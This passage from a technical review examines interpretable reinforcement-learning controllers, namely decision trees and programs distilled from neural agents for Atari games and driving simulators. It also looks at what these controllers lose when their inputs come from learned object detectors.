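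These figures measure agreement between OCAtari's two methods. The vision-based method is the reference, so it has no accuracy score of its own. Some of the disagreement is harmless or even reflects an advantage of the memory-based method. The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blink, and the memory-based list keeps them when they are not on the screen. A controller using this list has information that a player looking at the current frame would lack. However, the five-pixel tolerance is loose. It is wider than any of VIPER's five radii, if those are in pixels, so a high F1-score does not establish that a tree would choose the same action from both lists.

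OCAtari also leaves out fixed scenery, which it treats as background, and the mazes of Ms. Pac-Man are not in the console's memory at all. A tree that reads only the object list has to learn where the walls are from how the player moves. Despite this, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues found that small neural networks trained on object positions from the last two frames did as well as or better than image-reading networks in the eight games they tested. They suggest training the decision-making part on the memory-based list first and adapting it to a neural detector later.

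### A shortcut through the opponent's paddle

In the SCoBots design, an object detector processes the image, a second stage calculates relations between the objects, and a controller chooses an action. For their experiments, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues assumed that a trained detector was available and supplied object descriptions from OCAtari instead, because they wanted to study the reasoning and not the detection. They also examined learned, imperfect detection, which a later section covers.

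For each object, the controller's input could include its type, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation. A fixed set of functions added distances, speeds, velocities and other relations, so a tree could compare the positions of two objects in one test. The oracle was a small neural network that also read this list instead of images. It learned to play over 20 million frames, and the researchers then distilled it into a decision tree.

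The named inputs helped researchers uncover a flaw in Pong agents. The computer opponent follows the ball, so its paddle is nearly always at the ball's height. An agent can do well by following the opponent's paddle and ignoring the ball. When Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it active, an image-reading network failed even to catch the ball. Such networks had scored highly in the normal game, and heat maps of the important pixels had suggested sensible play. The researchers also built a version in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, so its position no longer reveals where the ball is.

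The SCoBots controller was retrained after the opponent's position was deleted from the inputs to the distance function. It then had to use the ball, and it coped with the altered games. This correction is much harder to make in an image-reading network, where no single input stands for the opponent's paddle. VIPER's feature list happened to leave out the opponent, so its tree could not use the shortcut directly. But if the oracle used it, the tree would have learned to reproduce the resulting moves from the ball's position, which in normal play is almost the same as the opponent's.

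INTERPRETER's Pong program, which consists of six conditional statements and scored 15.5, shows the same weakness. Most of the conditions test the ball's position or the difference in height between the player and the ball, but one tests the opponent's height. Replacing the opponent's height with the ball's height, without retraining, left the score in the normal game about the same and prevented the drop in the version with the stationary opponent. The program also doesn't use previous positions, so it has no information about the ball's velocity.

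### Oblique tests on object lists

INTERPRETER gets oblique tests from ordinary CART by adding the difference between every pair of features to the inputs before fitting the tree. Each node still compares one number with a threshold, but that number may now be the player's height minus the ball's, or a coordinate minus its previous value, which is a velocity. The original features came from OCAtari's memory-based method. The reasons given in the paper are that this saved computation and that object detection was not the main focus.

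In each run, INTERPRETER fitted ten trees, adding 10,000 game steps of data each time, and kept the best. With at most 64 nodes (about 32 leaves), the trees matched or beat their oracles in six of the eight Atari games. In Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders, 16 nodes could be enough. The games sometimes repeated an action at random, so the trees could not have succeeded by memorising a sequence of actions. The paper does not state what inputs the neural oracles used, but they were probably trained on the same object lists as the trees, since an appendix describes training them for "OC Atari".

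Without the added differences, no tree came close to its oracle, even at the largest sizes tested. VIPER's axis-aligned tree did get a perfect score in Pong, but it received the ball's velocity as an input. An axis-aligned tree on OCAtari's positions has to work out the velocity by comparing two coordinates, which takes many tests. VIPER's tree was also about twelve times larger, and with 31 nodes it had only broken even.

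The added differences come at a price. A list of p features has p(p − 1)/2 different pairs, so the number of inputs grows roughly with the square of the length of the list:

| Input | Features | Pairwise differences |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis, object list | 16 | 120 |
| Seaquest, object list without constant features | 54 | 1,431 |
| Seaquest, full object list | 172 | 14,706 |
| Four 84 by 84 screens | 28,224 | 398,282,976 |

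INTERPRETER ran out of memory on Kangaroo, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which have up to about 200 features. With 200 features, storing the differences between pairs of features for all 100,000 game steps would take about 8 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and the experiments ran on a single laptop processor. The solution was to remove features that never change, such as the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo. In Seaquest, this reduced the number of features from 172 to 54 and the number of differences by a factor of ten.

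The method would be impractical on pixels. The 398 million differences would take up 1.6 gigabytes for a single game step and about 160 terabytes for a full run. Removing constant pixels would eliminate borders and scenery, but most of the playing field would remain because the ball can cross it. The differences would also be of little use. Subtracting the ball's height from the paddle's gives the distance the paddle has to move, but the difference between two pixels only shows which spot is brighter. The tree would still have to search for the ball spot by spot.

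A tree can perform poorly even when its inputs are good. Tennis has only 16 features, and OCAtari's two methods agree almost perfectly on its objects, yet no program with up to 64 nodes matched the oracle. The researchers then trained two 32-node programs, one for when the player is above the net and one for when the player is below it, and used a single test to switch between them. This combination beat a single 64-node program. Since the inputs were the same, the difficulty lay in how CART builds a tree one test at a time, because splitting the court in two probably has little immediate benefit.

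Named features also make a program easier to repair. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the distilled program shot at enemies but seldom rescued divers. The researchers added one line at the top of the program that makes the agent go up if there is a diver. The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. But not every test on named features is meaningful. One test in the same program subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's height. CART had found that this number separated the oracle's actions in the training data, and there is no obvious other reason for the test.

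The choice of features also limits what a program can do. In the paper's example, a Seaquest agent cannot learn to surface for air if the feature list omits the oxygen level. Someone has to choose the features for each game, which is a difficult problem in general, according to the paper.

### Trees and programs from 2025 and 2026

Kohler and colleagues used VIPER's arrangement on a larger scale. They distilled publicly available DQN agents, which read screens, into trees, oblique trees, linear formulas and very small networks. The students read OCAtari's lists instead, and Kohler and colleagues say this was because the original input consists of pixels. The lists ranged from 20 numbers for Pong to 452 for Breakout, where each brick is presumably a separate object. The list for Seaquest had 180 numbers and the one for Space Invaders had 188.

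A game counted as solved if a student reached a fixed score, usually the lower of the DQN agent's score and a human's. The threshold for Pong was 14. Some fairly simple students passed it, and the best compromise between simplicity and score was a tree. No student solved Seaquest. Across all the tasks, which also included robots and classic control problems, the number of inputs best predicted how much computation a good student needed per decision. Finding the objects therefore removes only part of the difficulty of a crowded game, because a tree still has to handle 180 inputs.

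Much of the recent work on tree and program controllers avoids Atari. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) trains programs directly, without an oracle. Each test is a weighted sum of state features, and the program for cart-pole is a single test on the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The paper's VIPER baseline, with trees of depth 6, matched its oracle on cart-pole but scored 164 to the oracle's 283 on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. Distillation can therefore lose a good deal of performance even when the features are the simulator's own state variables.

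Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, used INTERPRETER's distillation method to grow trees of up to 1,024 leaves for control tasks and simulated robots, then pruned them. These trees read physical quantities such as angles and velocities. In a version of LunarLander with continuous thrust, pruning a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowered its average score only from 237 to 206. But on the two-legged robot Walker2d, even the full tree scored only 1,815, compared with 3,917 for the network.

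Two recent papers present Atari trees without a list of named objects. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) has trees for Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, along with linear formulas that approximate the boundaries between actions. The variables are numbered rather than named. One Ms. Pac-Man boundary, for instance, combines eight variables between x₂ and x₁₅, with weights as small as 0.000013.

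In *ReShap* (2026), the Atari trees split on 16 features, labelled F₁ to F₁₆, that a convolutional network extracts from the game. Its LunarLander trees instead split on eight physical variables, so a reader can tell that a test concerns, say, the lander's angle or whether a leg is touching the ground. The printed trees stop at a depth of three for legibility, but the reported scores are for the full trees. With A2C, one of the training methods, the network chose the same action throughout its test runs in both Atari games, and the distilled tree is a single leaf that matches the network perfectly on those runs without using any features.

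## What did the driving-simulator programs actually read?

The best-known programs for driving simulators read numbers that the simulator had already calculated, such as the car's position across the track. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to race a car and then searched for a short program that imitates it. They used TORCS, The Open Racing Car Simulator, which offers up to 89 sensor readings and, optionally, a 3D view from a chosen camera. Both the network and the program received 29 of the sensor readings and no images, so neither had to perceive anything, whereas the network in VIPER's Pong experiment took screen images as input.

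### A program made of PID controllers

The space of all possible programs is far too large to search, so Verma and colleagues restricted it with a sketch, a grammar that specifies the general form of the program. Their sketch allows proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers and conditions that switch between them. A PID controller, a standard engineering device, keeps a measured quantity near a target by adding three weighted terms: the current error, the sum of recent errors, and the change since the previous reading. Each condition checks whether a weighted sum of sensor readings is positive, and a program can join several conditions with "and" or "or". The result resembles an oblique tree with a PID controller in each leaf.

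The steering program for the Aalborg track is a single PID controller:

steering = 0.97 × (0 − p₀) + 0.05 × Σ(0 − pᵢ) + 49.98 × (p₁ − p₀)

Here p₀ is the latest track position, p₁ is the one before, and the sum covers the last five positions. Track position is 0 on the centre line, 1 at the left edge and −1 at the right edge. Steering ranges from −1 (fully right) to 1 (fully left). If the car has been at 0.2 for five readings, the first two terms give −0.24, a moderate right turn. If it has also drifted left by 0.002 since the previous reading, the third term adds −0.10.

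The acceleration program reads two sensors, engine speed and track position. Its target engine speed, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.44 if the track position is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. On a track 10 metres wide, 0.001 is 5 millimetres, so the car meets this condition only for an instant as it crosses the line, and the target is 0.40 nearly all the time.

### The search and its results

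The search method is called NDPS (neurally directed program search). It works as follows:

1. The neural oracle drives a lap, which provides a first set of sensor histories and matching actions.
2. NDPS generates a pool of programs that imitate these actions closely, races them, and starts from the one with the highest reward.
3. As in DAgger, the current program drives a lap, the oracle labels it, and NDPS adds the resulting histories to the set.
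4. NDPS lists programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, and tunes their numbers with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to choose the next values to test. It keeps the program whose actions are closest to the oracle's.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the reward stops improving.

Verma and colleagues tested the importance of each component by removing them one at a time. The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds:

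| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural oracle | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| NDPS program | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| NDPS without conditions | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Search without an oracle | 2:07 | none in 12 hours |
| NDPS without added histories | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |
| NDPS without the sketch | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |

"None" means the search found no program that could complete the race. The program was 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on Aalborg, but it steered much more smoothly. On Aalborg, the standard deviation of its steering commands was 0.25, compared with 0.90 for the network. Removing the conditions made almost no difference on CG-Speedway-1, where the printed acceleration program switches targets only within 0.0001 of the centre line.

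The sketch was essential, and it already contained much knowledge about driving. Engineers have long used PID controllers for such tasks, and the search mainly had to choose the sensors and weights.

### What the sensors had already worked out

Verma and colleagues do not list their 29 sensors. *300 lines of python code to demonstrate DDPG with Keras* (yanpanlau, 2016) includes a TORCS driver that uses the same learning algorithm and reads 29 numbers from eight types of sensor. Verma's 29 inputs are probably the same. *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013), the manual for a TORCS competition, defines the sensors.

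| Sensor | Numbers | What a camera-based driver would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Track position | 1 | find both edges of the road, correct for perspective and compare the car's offset with the road's width |
| Angle between car and track | 1 | estimate the road's direction at the car's position |
| Distance to the track edge, up to 200 metres | 19 | estimate the distance to the edge in 19 directions |
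| Speed forwards, sideways and vertically | 3 | compare successive frames and know their scale |
| Rotation speed of each wheel | 4 | nothing, since a car can measure this directly |
| Engine speed | 1 | nothing, for the same reason |

The printed programs use two sensors, engine speed and track position. Engine speed is easy to obtain in a real car, but track position is much harder, and it is the steering program's only input. TORCS calculates track position from its own description of the track, so glare, shadows and worn road markings cannot affect it. The competition software can add random noise, but according to Loiacono and colleagues, only to the sensors that measure distances to the track edge and to opponents.

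### Missing readings and wrong readings

To test robustness, Verma and colleagues made the track-position and engine-speed sensors fail at random, because they knew the program depended on both. A failed sensor returned a null value instead of a number. With a 50% chance of failure, the program drove 1,976 metres on CG-Speedway-1 and 1,477 metres on Aalborg before crashing, while the network drove 21 and 71 metres. At 90%, the program drove 200 and 287 metres, and the network 17 and 20. The program was clearly more robust, but even at 50% it crashed before completing one 2,588-metre lap of Aalborg.

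A null reading is a relatively mild fault because software can detect it. The controller can then keep using the last good value, slow down or stop. But if a camera system mistakes a shadow for the edge of the road, it returns a plausible number, and the steering program has no second measurement to check it against.

The printed weights show how much an error in such a number could disturb the steering. Suppose a camera system places the car 0.01 too far left in a single frame, an error of 5 centimetres on a 10-metre track. The steering program multiplies the apparent sideways movement by 49.98, so the command shifts by 0.51 to the right, about half the maximum. At the next step, the reading returns to normal and the command shifts by about 0.50 to the left.

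A persistent error is more dangerous and harder to notice. If every reading is 0.3 too far left, the program steers until the reported position is 0, and the car settles 1.5 metres to the right of the centre line. With an error of 1, it would settle on the edge of the track. The steering would look smooth in both cases. The experiment with null values did not test either kind of error.

### Unseen tracks

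After training on CG-Speedway-1, the program also completed two unfamiliar tracks of similar difficulty, and after training on Aalborg it completed two more. The network crashed on all four, after 1,608 to 3,232 metres.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program coped better because it drove more slowly. The original reward is

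β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|,

where V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track, d its distance from the centre line, and β is 1. The first term rewards progress along the track, and the other two penalise moving sideways and driving fast away from the centre. Rajabpour and colleagues reduced β to 0.5, which makes speed less valuable, and trained new networks.

Only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the first training track, but 76% and 69% of those 13 also completed its two test tracks. On Aalborg, four of 15 networks learned to complete the track, and all four also completed both test tracks. They lapped Aalborg in 2:24 on average, faster than the program. The sample is small and most training runs failed, but a program is evidently not necessary for this kind of transfer. These experiments did not test transfer between roads that look different, because the sensors report track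 position in the same way on every track.

### What the proofs cover

Verma and colleagues proved two kinds of property, the first of which is smoothness. If the changes between the last six engine-speed readings add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The printed weights are consistent with this bound. Switching between the two target speeds accounts for up to about 0.16 of the change, and most of the rest comes from the term for the change in engine speed.

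For steering, the paper gives the same limit of 0.006 on changes in track position and a maximum change of 0.11 in the command. But in both printed steering programs, a single change of 0.005 in track position moves the steering by about 0.25, so one of the published numbers is probably a misprint.

The second kind of property is a bound on the commands. If engine speed stays between 0 and 1 and track position between −1 and 1, the steering command stays between −101.08 and 101.08, and the acceleration command between −54.53 and 53.03. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds are not very useful in TORCS, which limits commands to a much smaller range, but offer them to show that such proofs are possible. They did not expect verifiers of the time to do the same for their neural network, because its layers had 600 nodes and Reluplex had been tested only on layers of at most 300.

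None of these results proves that the car stays on the track, because the proofs don't model how the car moves or how the track bends. A program that always steered straight ahead would be perfectly smooth but would leave the road at the first bend. The bounds also assume that track position lies between −1 and 1, meaning the car is still on the track. The toy Pong proof went further because it combined the tree with the game's laws of motion.

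Verma and colleagues write that they "only considered environments with symbolic inputs" and describe perceptual inputs as a natural next step that may bring new algorithmic challenges.

### PROPEL: improving the oracle and the program together

The follow-up study, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019), again used 29 TORCS sensors, and its printed acceleration program again reads only track position and engine speed. The study changed the training method to one called PROPEL. A fixed oracle may drive in a way that no short program can reproduce, so PROPEL starts with a simple program and trains a neural network to add small corrections to its commands. Because the corrections are small, the combined driver stays close to something a program can express. PROPEL then distils this driver into a new program, using DAgger-style imitation, and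 repeats the cycle.

The researchers trained each method 25 times on each of five tracks. The table shows the median of the best lap times in seconds, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets. "Crash" means more than half of the runs failed.

| Track | Neural network | NDPS program | VIPER tree | PROPEL program | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 84 (24%) | 94 (4%) | 78 (4%) |
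| E-Road | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 88 (28%) | 119 (4%) | 79 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 111 (40%) | 147 (12%) | 110 (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | crash (68%) | crash (68%) | crash (68%) | 125 (16%) | 119 (24%) |
| Alpine-2 | crash (92%) | crash (92%) | crash (92%) | 257 (16%) | 236 (36%) |

NDPS and VIPER crashed exactly as often as the network they imitated. PROPEL avoided many of these crashes, but it needed a good starting point. It started from a hand-written PID controller that never crashed and lapped G-Track in about 313 seconds. When it started from the neural network instead, it also failed on the two hardest tracks.

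The trees were faster than the programs but transferred less well. Training on each of the five tracks and testing on the other four gives 20 combinations. The PROPEL program finished most of its runs in ten of them, the tree in five and the network in two. Verma, Le and colleagues also used Z3 to verify a smoothness property of the acceleration program, which took 0.49 seconds. If engine speed changes by less than 0.003 in total over six readings, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.63. Again, this property concerns the commands and not the path of the car.

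### Control trees for lanes and traffic

Trees can also learn to drive without an oracle. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues developed trees in which each test uses one feature and each leaf contains a linear formula for the action. Standard neural-network training needs gradients, which an abrupt yes-or-no test doesn't provide. Their training method therefore uses the abrupt tests to make decisions and a smooth version of them to calculate gradients. This avoids the loss of performance that comes from training a smooth tree and simplifying it afterwards.

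In the lane-keeping task of highway-env, a simple traffic simulator, the tree received 12 numbers, including the car's lateral position, heading, lateral speed and rate of turn. The other three driving tasks came from Flow, a framework in which one controlled car tries to smooth the flow of traffic. Their input contained the position and speed of every vehicle, which makes 44 numbers for a ring road with 22 cars. If the road has several lanes, the input also includes each car's lane, for a total of 66. No car could get this information from its own camera, since other vehicles would block much of the view.

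In lane keeping, where the score cannot exceed about 500, a 16-leaf tree with two features per leaf formula scored 459, and a neural network with 69,377 parameters scored 478. DAgger again made a large difference. An ordinary tree with 256 leaves scored −359 when trained only on the network's own driving, while one with 16 leaves scored 395 when trained with DAgger. On the multi-lane ring, the two-feature tree outscored the large network 1,280 to 1,012.

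Paleja and colleagues also ran a tree on physical robots, with 14 small vehicles on a figure-eight course. The tree's tests still used the vehicles' speeds and positions. They argue that such trees are much easier to verify than neural networks, but their driving results are average rewards, not proofs.

A parking program from 2020, described by Rajabpour and colleagues, has similar inputs. It reads the distances to the cars in front and behind, the car's horizontal coordinate and its angle. It drives forward to the left until the gap in front shrinks to a threshold, reverses to the right, and repeats this until it can pull out. The program receives the gaps as numbers, though measuring them from a camera would be a substantial task in itself.

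### Driving programs from 2025 and 2026

Recent driving programs often come from language models. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to write both Python driving programs and increasingly difficult traffic situations for them in CARLA, a realistic city-driving simulator. CARLA can produce camera images, but the prompt for the driving program lists numerical inputs such as the path of the lane's centre, the car's lateral offset and its heading error. Each program is scored in a situation by its success rate over 100 episodes.

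The final controller consists of a collection of programs and picks one at random at the start of each episode. The probabilities are set to maximize the worst-case success rate. Sygkounas and colleagues mention verifiability as an advantage of programs, but a safety proof would have to cover every program the controller might pick.

*ADRD* (2025) uses one language-model agent to plan driving tactics and another to turn them into a function. The function reads supplied variables about the vehicles and the road, so, like the other driving programs, it does no perception itself. It returns one of five actions: change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down, or do nothing.

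*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving in the CARLA Simulator* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), which covers about 100 papers, lists safety guarantees among the wider field's persistent challenges.

Three preprint searches covered trees in CARLA, trees in highway-env, and programs in CARLA or MetaDrive (another driving simulator). They found no tree or program from 2025 or 2026 that reads camera images directly, and none of any kind in MetaDrive. The searches did not cover news or the wider web, so they may have missed some. Later sections describe two projects that do start from images, iTRACE, which works with highway scenes, and a camera-based emergency-braking system.

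## What is lost when a learned object detector feeds the rules?

The loss depends heavily on the game. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) measured it in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* by giving SCoBots controllers the output of a neural detector instead of OCAtari's object lists. A neural controller's score fell from 19.0 to 16.8 in Pong and from 93.0 to 65.0 in Boxing. Converting the controllers into if-then rules lowered scores further. Grandien and colleagues tested every combination, so the two losses can be compared.

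### From image to objects to relations to action

The agents keep the three stages of the SCoBots design. The object extractor lists the objects in the latest frames, the relation extractor computes distances, speeds and similar numbers from that list, and the action selector, here a neural network or a set of rules, chooses a joystick move. Only the first stage handles pixels. The second stage has no way to identify wrong positions, so it passes every detection error on to the third.

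The second stage also has to fit a varying number of objects into a fixed-length list. The experimenter decides in advance how many objects of each type the list can hold. The extractor sorts the detected objects by distance from the player, fills the available places and discards the rest. If an object is missing, every relation that involves it is set to zero, which can mislead the controller because zero is also a normal value. For example, when the detector misses the ball in Pong, the distance between ball and paddle is recorded as 0, as if the two were touching.

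### Where the detector's training signal comes from

A simulator can supply the correct position of every object in every frame, and a detector can learn from these labels. Most camera images have no such labels, and people cannot label the millions of frames that an agent sees during training. *Concept-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Limited to No Human Labels* (Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents LICORICE, a method that needs fewer labels. It alternates between learning to predict named quantities, such as object positions, and learning to act, and it uses an ensemble of models to choose the images most worth labelling. In three environments, 500 labels or fewer were enough.

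Unsupervised object discovery needs no position labels. The detector learns to reconstruct each image from a small number of parts, which tend to correspond to objects. But training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the detector may miss an object that is vital to the game and covers only a few pixels.

A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, can take over the labelling or write code that does it. In a first test, Ye and colleagues found that labels from such a model reduced performance very little. However, the detector also learns the model's mistakes.

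Grandien and colleagues used unsupervised discovery, and iTRACE, described below, uses language models.

### Finding objects without position labels

The detector is based on SPACE, the object-discovery network that averaged only 31% in the earlier comparison with OCAtari's lists. SPACE is a variational autoencoder, so its encoder compresses an image into a short code and its decoder redraws the image from that code. Part of the code describes the background. For the foreground, SPACE divides the image into a grid, here 16 by 16 cells, and the code records for each cell whether it contains an object, where the object's box lies and what the object looks like. Training also discourages the encoder from detecting too many objects.

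To improve on SPACE, Grandien and colleagues added two training penalties from an earlier method called MOC (motion and object continuity). For the first, they built a picture of the empty background from 100 frames and checked it by eye. Anything in a new frame that differs from this background has probably moved, so the penalty pushes the detector's boxes towards it. The second penalty makes the codes of one object similar in successive frames and keeps the codes of different objects apart. After training, the agent needs only the part of the encoder that finds foreground objects.

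The codes are unlabelled, so the k-means algorithm sorts them into groups around central points, with one group for each type of object in the game. A new object gets the type of the nearest central point. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not entirely unsupervised, because OCAtari supplied both the number of types and a small set of labelled examples for naming the groups. They also wrote rules for Pong and Boxing that discard boxes outside the playing area.

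Finally, a tracker gives each object a previous position by matching every detection to the closest object in the preceding frame. This can fail when two objects cross or overlap. If the detector misses an object in one frame, the tracker drops it and treats it as new when it reappears. Missing the ball in a single frame therefore removes its position in that frame and its speed in the next.

The training images came from 2,048 short sequences of random play. In Pong and Boxing, all objects are visible from the start. But in a game where some objects appear only after the player reaches a certain point, random play might never show them, and someone would first have to train an agent to collect the images.

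### Turning the network into rules with ECLAIRE

The neural controllers were small, with one or two hidden layers of 64 units, and learned by reinforcement learning over 10 million frames. Grandien and colleagues then used ECLAIRE, a program that extracts rules from a trained network. ECLAIRE is a "decompositional" method, meaning that it uses the activity inside the network as well as its inputs and outputs. It produces rules of the form

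IF (x₁ > v₁) AND (x₂ ≤ v₂) AND ... THEN action k,

where each x is a relation, such as the distance to the ball, and each v is a threshold found during extraction.

To collect the example inputs that ECLAIRE needs, the researchers let the network play, replaced a quarter of its actions with random ones, and recorded 50,000 sets of relations. The random actions lead to situations that the network would normally avoid. But unlike the students in DAgger and VIPER, ECLAIRE's rules are never used to play during training, so some of the loss may come from compounding errors.

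Several rules can also apply at once and recommend different actions, which cannot happen in a decision tree. The agent then follows the rule with the highest confidence. Grandien and colleagues list these conflicts as a limitation, along with the large number of rules and their long conditions. Verifying such a controller would require encoding the confidence ranking as well as the rules.

### What each step cost

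The table gives average scores over five episodes, with standard deviations, for controllers that started as networks with two hidden layers. "True objects" come from OCAtari. The maximum score is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

| Controller | Objects | Pong, selected relations | Boxing, all relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | true | 19.0 ± 1.9 | 93.0 ± 3.9 |
| Rules | true | 15.0 ± 3.0 | 91.2 ± 7.7 |
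| Neural network | learned | 16.8 ± 2.3 | 65.0 ± 11.3 |
| Rules | learned | 14.4 ± 2.6 | 51.8 ± 8.2 |

These are the settings in which rules on learned objects scored highest. The Pong controllers received only the relations that people had judged relevant to the game, while the Boxing controllers received all of them. Subtracting each score from the one in the first row gives the cost of each change:

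| Change | Points lost in Pong | Points lost in Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Rules instead of the network | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Learned objects instead of true ones | 2.2 | 28.0 |
| Sum of these two losses | 6.2 | 29.8 |
| Both changes at once | 4.6 | 41.2 |

In Pong, extracting rules lowered the score more than using the learned detector did, and an agent with both changes still beat the human score of 9.3. In Boxing, extracting rules barely lowered the score when the objects were correct, but lowered it by 13.2 points when they came from the learned detector, so the combined loss is larger than the sum of the two separate losses. The resulting score of 51.8 is far above the human score of 4.3 but far below the 90.3 of a network that takes the screen pixels as input.

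The other settings suggest that the two losses can amplify each other when the full list of relations is used. Grandien and colleagues tested each game with both lists of relations and both network depths, eight settings in all. The combined loss exceeded the sum of the two losses in three of the four settings with the full list and in none of the four with the selected list. One possible reason is that a single detection error affects many relations in the full list. If the list counts both directions, three objects have six distances between them, and an error in one object's position changes four. Each changed distance can cross a threshold in some rule.

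The full list of relations also caused trouble when there was no perception error. In Pong, with all relations and true objects, the two-layer network scored 17.4, but the rules extracted from it scored only 4.8. With learned objects, the network scored 16.8 and the rules −7.6. Much of the success in Pong therefore depended on people choosing the relations. Raman, Milani and Fang, in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this kind of choice as slow, costly and without performance guarantees, and propose algorithms to automate it.

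Five episodes per score are too few to settle the finer comparisons. Estimated roughly from the standard deviations, the standard error of the 28-point perception loss in Boxing is about 5 points, so that loss is clear. The combined loss exceeds the sum of the two separate losses by 11.4 points, but this difference has a standard error of about 7 and could be chance. The ranking of the two losses in Pong is also uncertain, since they differ by 1.8 points with a standard error of 1.7. The researchers trained each network only once, and a second run might have turned out differently. In one Pong setting, rules on learned objects scored higher than rules on true objects (−3.2 versus −15.8).

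Grandien and colleagues apparently trained a separate network for each type of input, so the networks that read learned objects could adapt to the detector's consistent errors. If the detector always placed the ball two pixels too high, for example, such a network could learn to aim two pixels lower. A controller developed on true positions and connected to the detector afterwards would not have adapted to these errors, so its performance could well drop more, but the experiment didn't test that arrangement.

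### Good detection scores, poor play

The detector had its highest F-score in Boxing, the game where using it hurt performance the most. Grandien and colleagues calculated F-scores for three games by comparing the detector's output with OCAtari's lists, the same kind of measure used in OCAtari's own evaluation. Pong scored slightly lower than Boxing, mainly because the detector often missed the ball. From these scores, the researchers had expected the detectors for both games to be good enough for play.

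There are several possible explanations, which the experiment does not separate. The F-score counts a detection as correct if the centre of its box is close enough to the true centre, but a boxer may need a more precise distance to its opponent. The F-score also leaves out the tracker, which has difficulty with overlapping objects, and boxers spend much of a match close together. The test images also came from random play, whereas a trained boxer probably spends more time near its opponent.

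In Skiing, the detector found and correctly identified only about four out of five objects, and it labelled many trees as the player. The relation extractor sorts objects by their distance from the player, so mistaking a tree for the skier can change both the distances and the order of the other objects. The detector also doesn't output which way an object is facing. OCAtari's list for Skiing includes the skier's orientation, according to Delfosse and colleagues, and the game is hard to play without it. Grandien and colleagues expected the detector to be inadequate for Skiing but did not measure its effect on play. They had excluded the game from that part of the study because its rewards arrive so late that even image-reading networks have difficulty learning it.

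### iTRACE: features named and extracted by language models

People still did a good deal of the work in these experiments, such as choosing the relations and writing the filters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models*, tried to automate it with a method called iTRACE:

1. A version of GPT-4o receives a description of the task and example images, and lists the quantities that matter for the next action. The researchers ask 50 times and keep the most common answer.
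2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a Python function that calculates these quantities from an image. Segment Anything, a general-purpose vision model, first divides the image into regions. The researchers request 50 functions, discard those that crash or always return the same values, and choose from the largest group with identical outputs.
3. The chosen function labels a set of images, and a small convolutional network learns to produce the same numbers. Li and colleagues used 7,000 images for training, 2,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.
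4. A control tree of the type developed by Paleja and colleagues learns to act on the network's output by reinforcement learning, without an oracle.

The third step is for speed. In Skiing, the Python function took 308 seconds to process 128 images, and the network took 0.014 seconds. Reinforcement learning with the Python function would have taken weeks.

Li and colleagues also considered having the language model label the images itself. When they showed GPT-4o a Skiing image with a numbered grid, it got the relative positions of two trees wrong. A function that calculates positions from measured regions avoids this problem if it selects the right regions.

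The iTRACE experiments use three environments. For Skiing, GPT-4o chose seven features: the horizontal positions of the next gate's two poles, the gate's vertical position, the coordinates of the nearest tree, and the skier's horizontal position and speed. In BabyAI, a grid world where the agent must reach a red ball, the six features are the ball's coordinates, whether it is visible, and whether the way is blocked ahead, to the left and to the right. In Highway, a simple driving simulator seen from above, the features are the car's position and speed, whether there is a lane on either side, and the positions and speeds of the nearest cars in the same and adjacent lanes.

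The next table shows how closely the network reproduced the function's output. Speeds are missing because the system calculates them by subtracting positions in successive frames.

| Environment | Mean squared error of positions | Accuracy of yes-or-no features | Functions in the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 0.0002 to 0.0039 | none | 36 of 50 |
| BabyAI | 0.0001 | 97.2% to 100% | 2 of 50 |
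| Highway | 0.0000 for the agent's car; 0.021, 0.027 and 1.153 for other cars | 94.8% and 98.8% | 2 of 50 |

Li and colleagues instructed the model to express positions as fractions of the image's width or height. On that scale, the largest error in Skiing is a typical miss of about 6%. If this is the tree's horizontal position, as the order of the features suggests, the miss is about 10 pixels on Atari's 160-pixel-wide screen. The error of 1.153 in Highway would be a typical miss larger than the entire image. It appears to be for the car ahead in the same lane, arguably the most important object on the road. The position may have been on a different scale, or a special value for "no car ahead" may have inflated the error. Li and colleagues mention one feature with a notably higher error but do not explain it.

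### Accurate compared with what?

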